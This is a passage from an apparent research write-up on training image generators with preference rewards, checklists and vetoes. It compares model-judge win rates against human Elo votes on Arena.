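| Win rate over the original FLUX.2-dev (%) | Arena reward, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena reward, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
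|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward alone | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Faithfulness checklist added | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| Gated constraint added | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| Vetoes added | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

Adding both checklists raised the win rate by 9 to 14 points with every reward model and judge. Increasing the number of votes from 10,000 to 5.6 million raised it by about as much, but less consistently across judges. The vetoes did not measurably improve the win rate on their own, although averaging the two runs did better than either run.

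The judges still disagree about the preference reward, possibly because Qwen3.6-27B is both the backbone of Arena's reward model and the judge that answers the checklists. The two rewards may therefore share blind spots, whereas PickScore has an unrelated backbone.

### Live votes from people

Arena's users then compared the trained generators with others on the site. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1132.8 to 1190 Elo with the checklists and to 1202 after averaging. Ideogram 4, trained with the checklists and a reward for correct text, rose from 1204 to 1223.5.

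On the usual Elo scale, a generator that leads another by $d$ points should win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their comparisons, so we can compare the human votes with the model judges' verdicts. The last two columns assume that the live versions used Arena's reward model.

| Trained generator | Elo gain | Implied human win rate | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, checklists | 57 | 58% | 64.2% | 56.1% |
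| FLUX.2-dev, averaged | 69 | 60% | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Ideogram 4, checklists | 20 | 53% | 55.3% | 62.3% |

Within the published margins of error, the human win rate is 57% to 62% for the averaged FLUX.2-dev and 51% to 55% for Ideogram 4. Both generators improved, but Gemini's estimate of the gain was too high for FLUX.2-dev, and GPT-5.4's was too high for Ideogram 4. The further rise from 1190 to 1202 is smaller than the margin of error, so it isn't possible to confirm from the live votes that averaging helped.

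These human votes are the best evidence that a combined reward can still work under the distribution shift that training causes, because people judged images from the trained generators. But they apply only to the recipe as a whole. Ban and colleagues didn't report live scores for generators trained on the preference reward alone or on fewer votes, so the evidence for the separate contributions of checklists and votes still comes from model judges.
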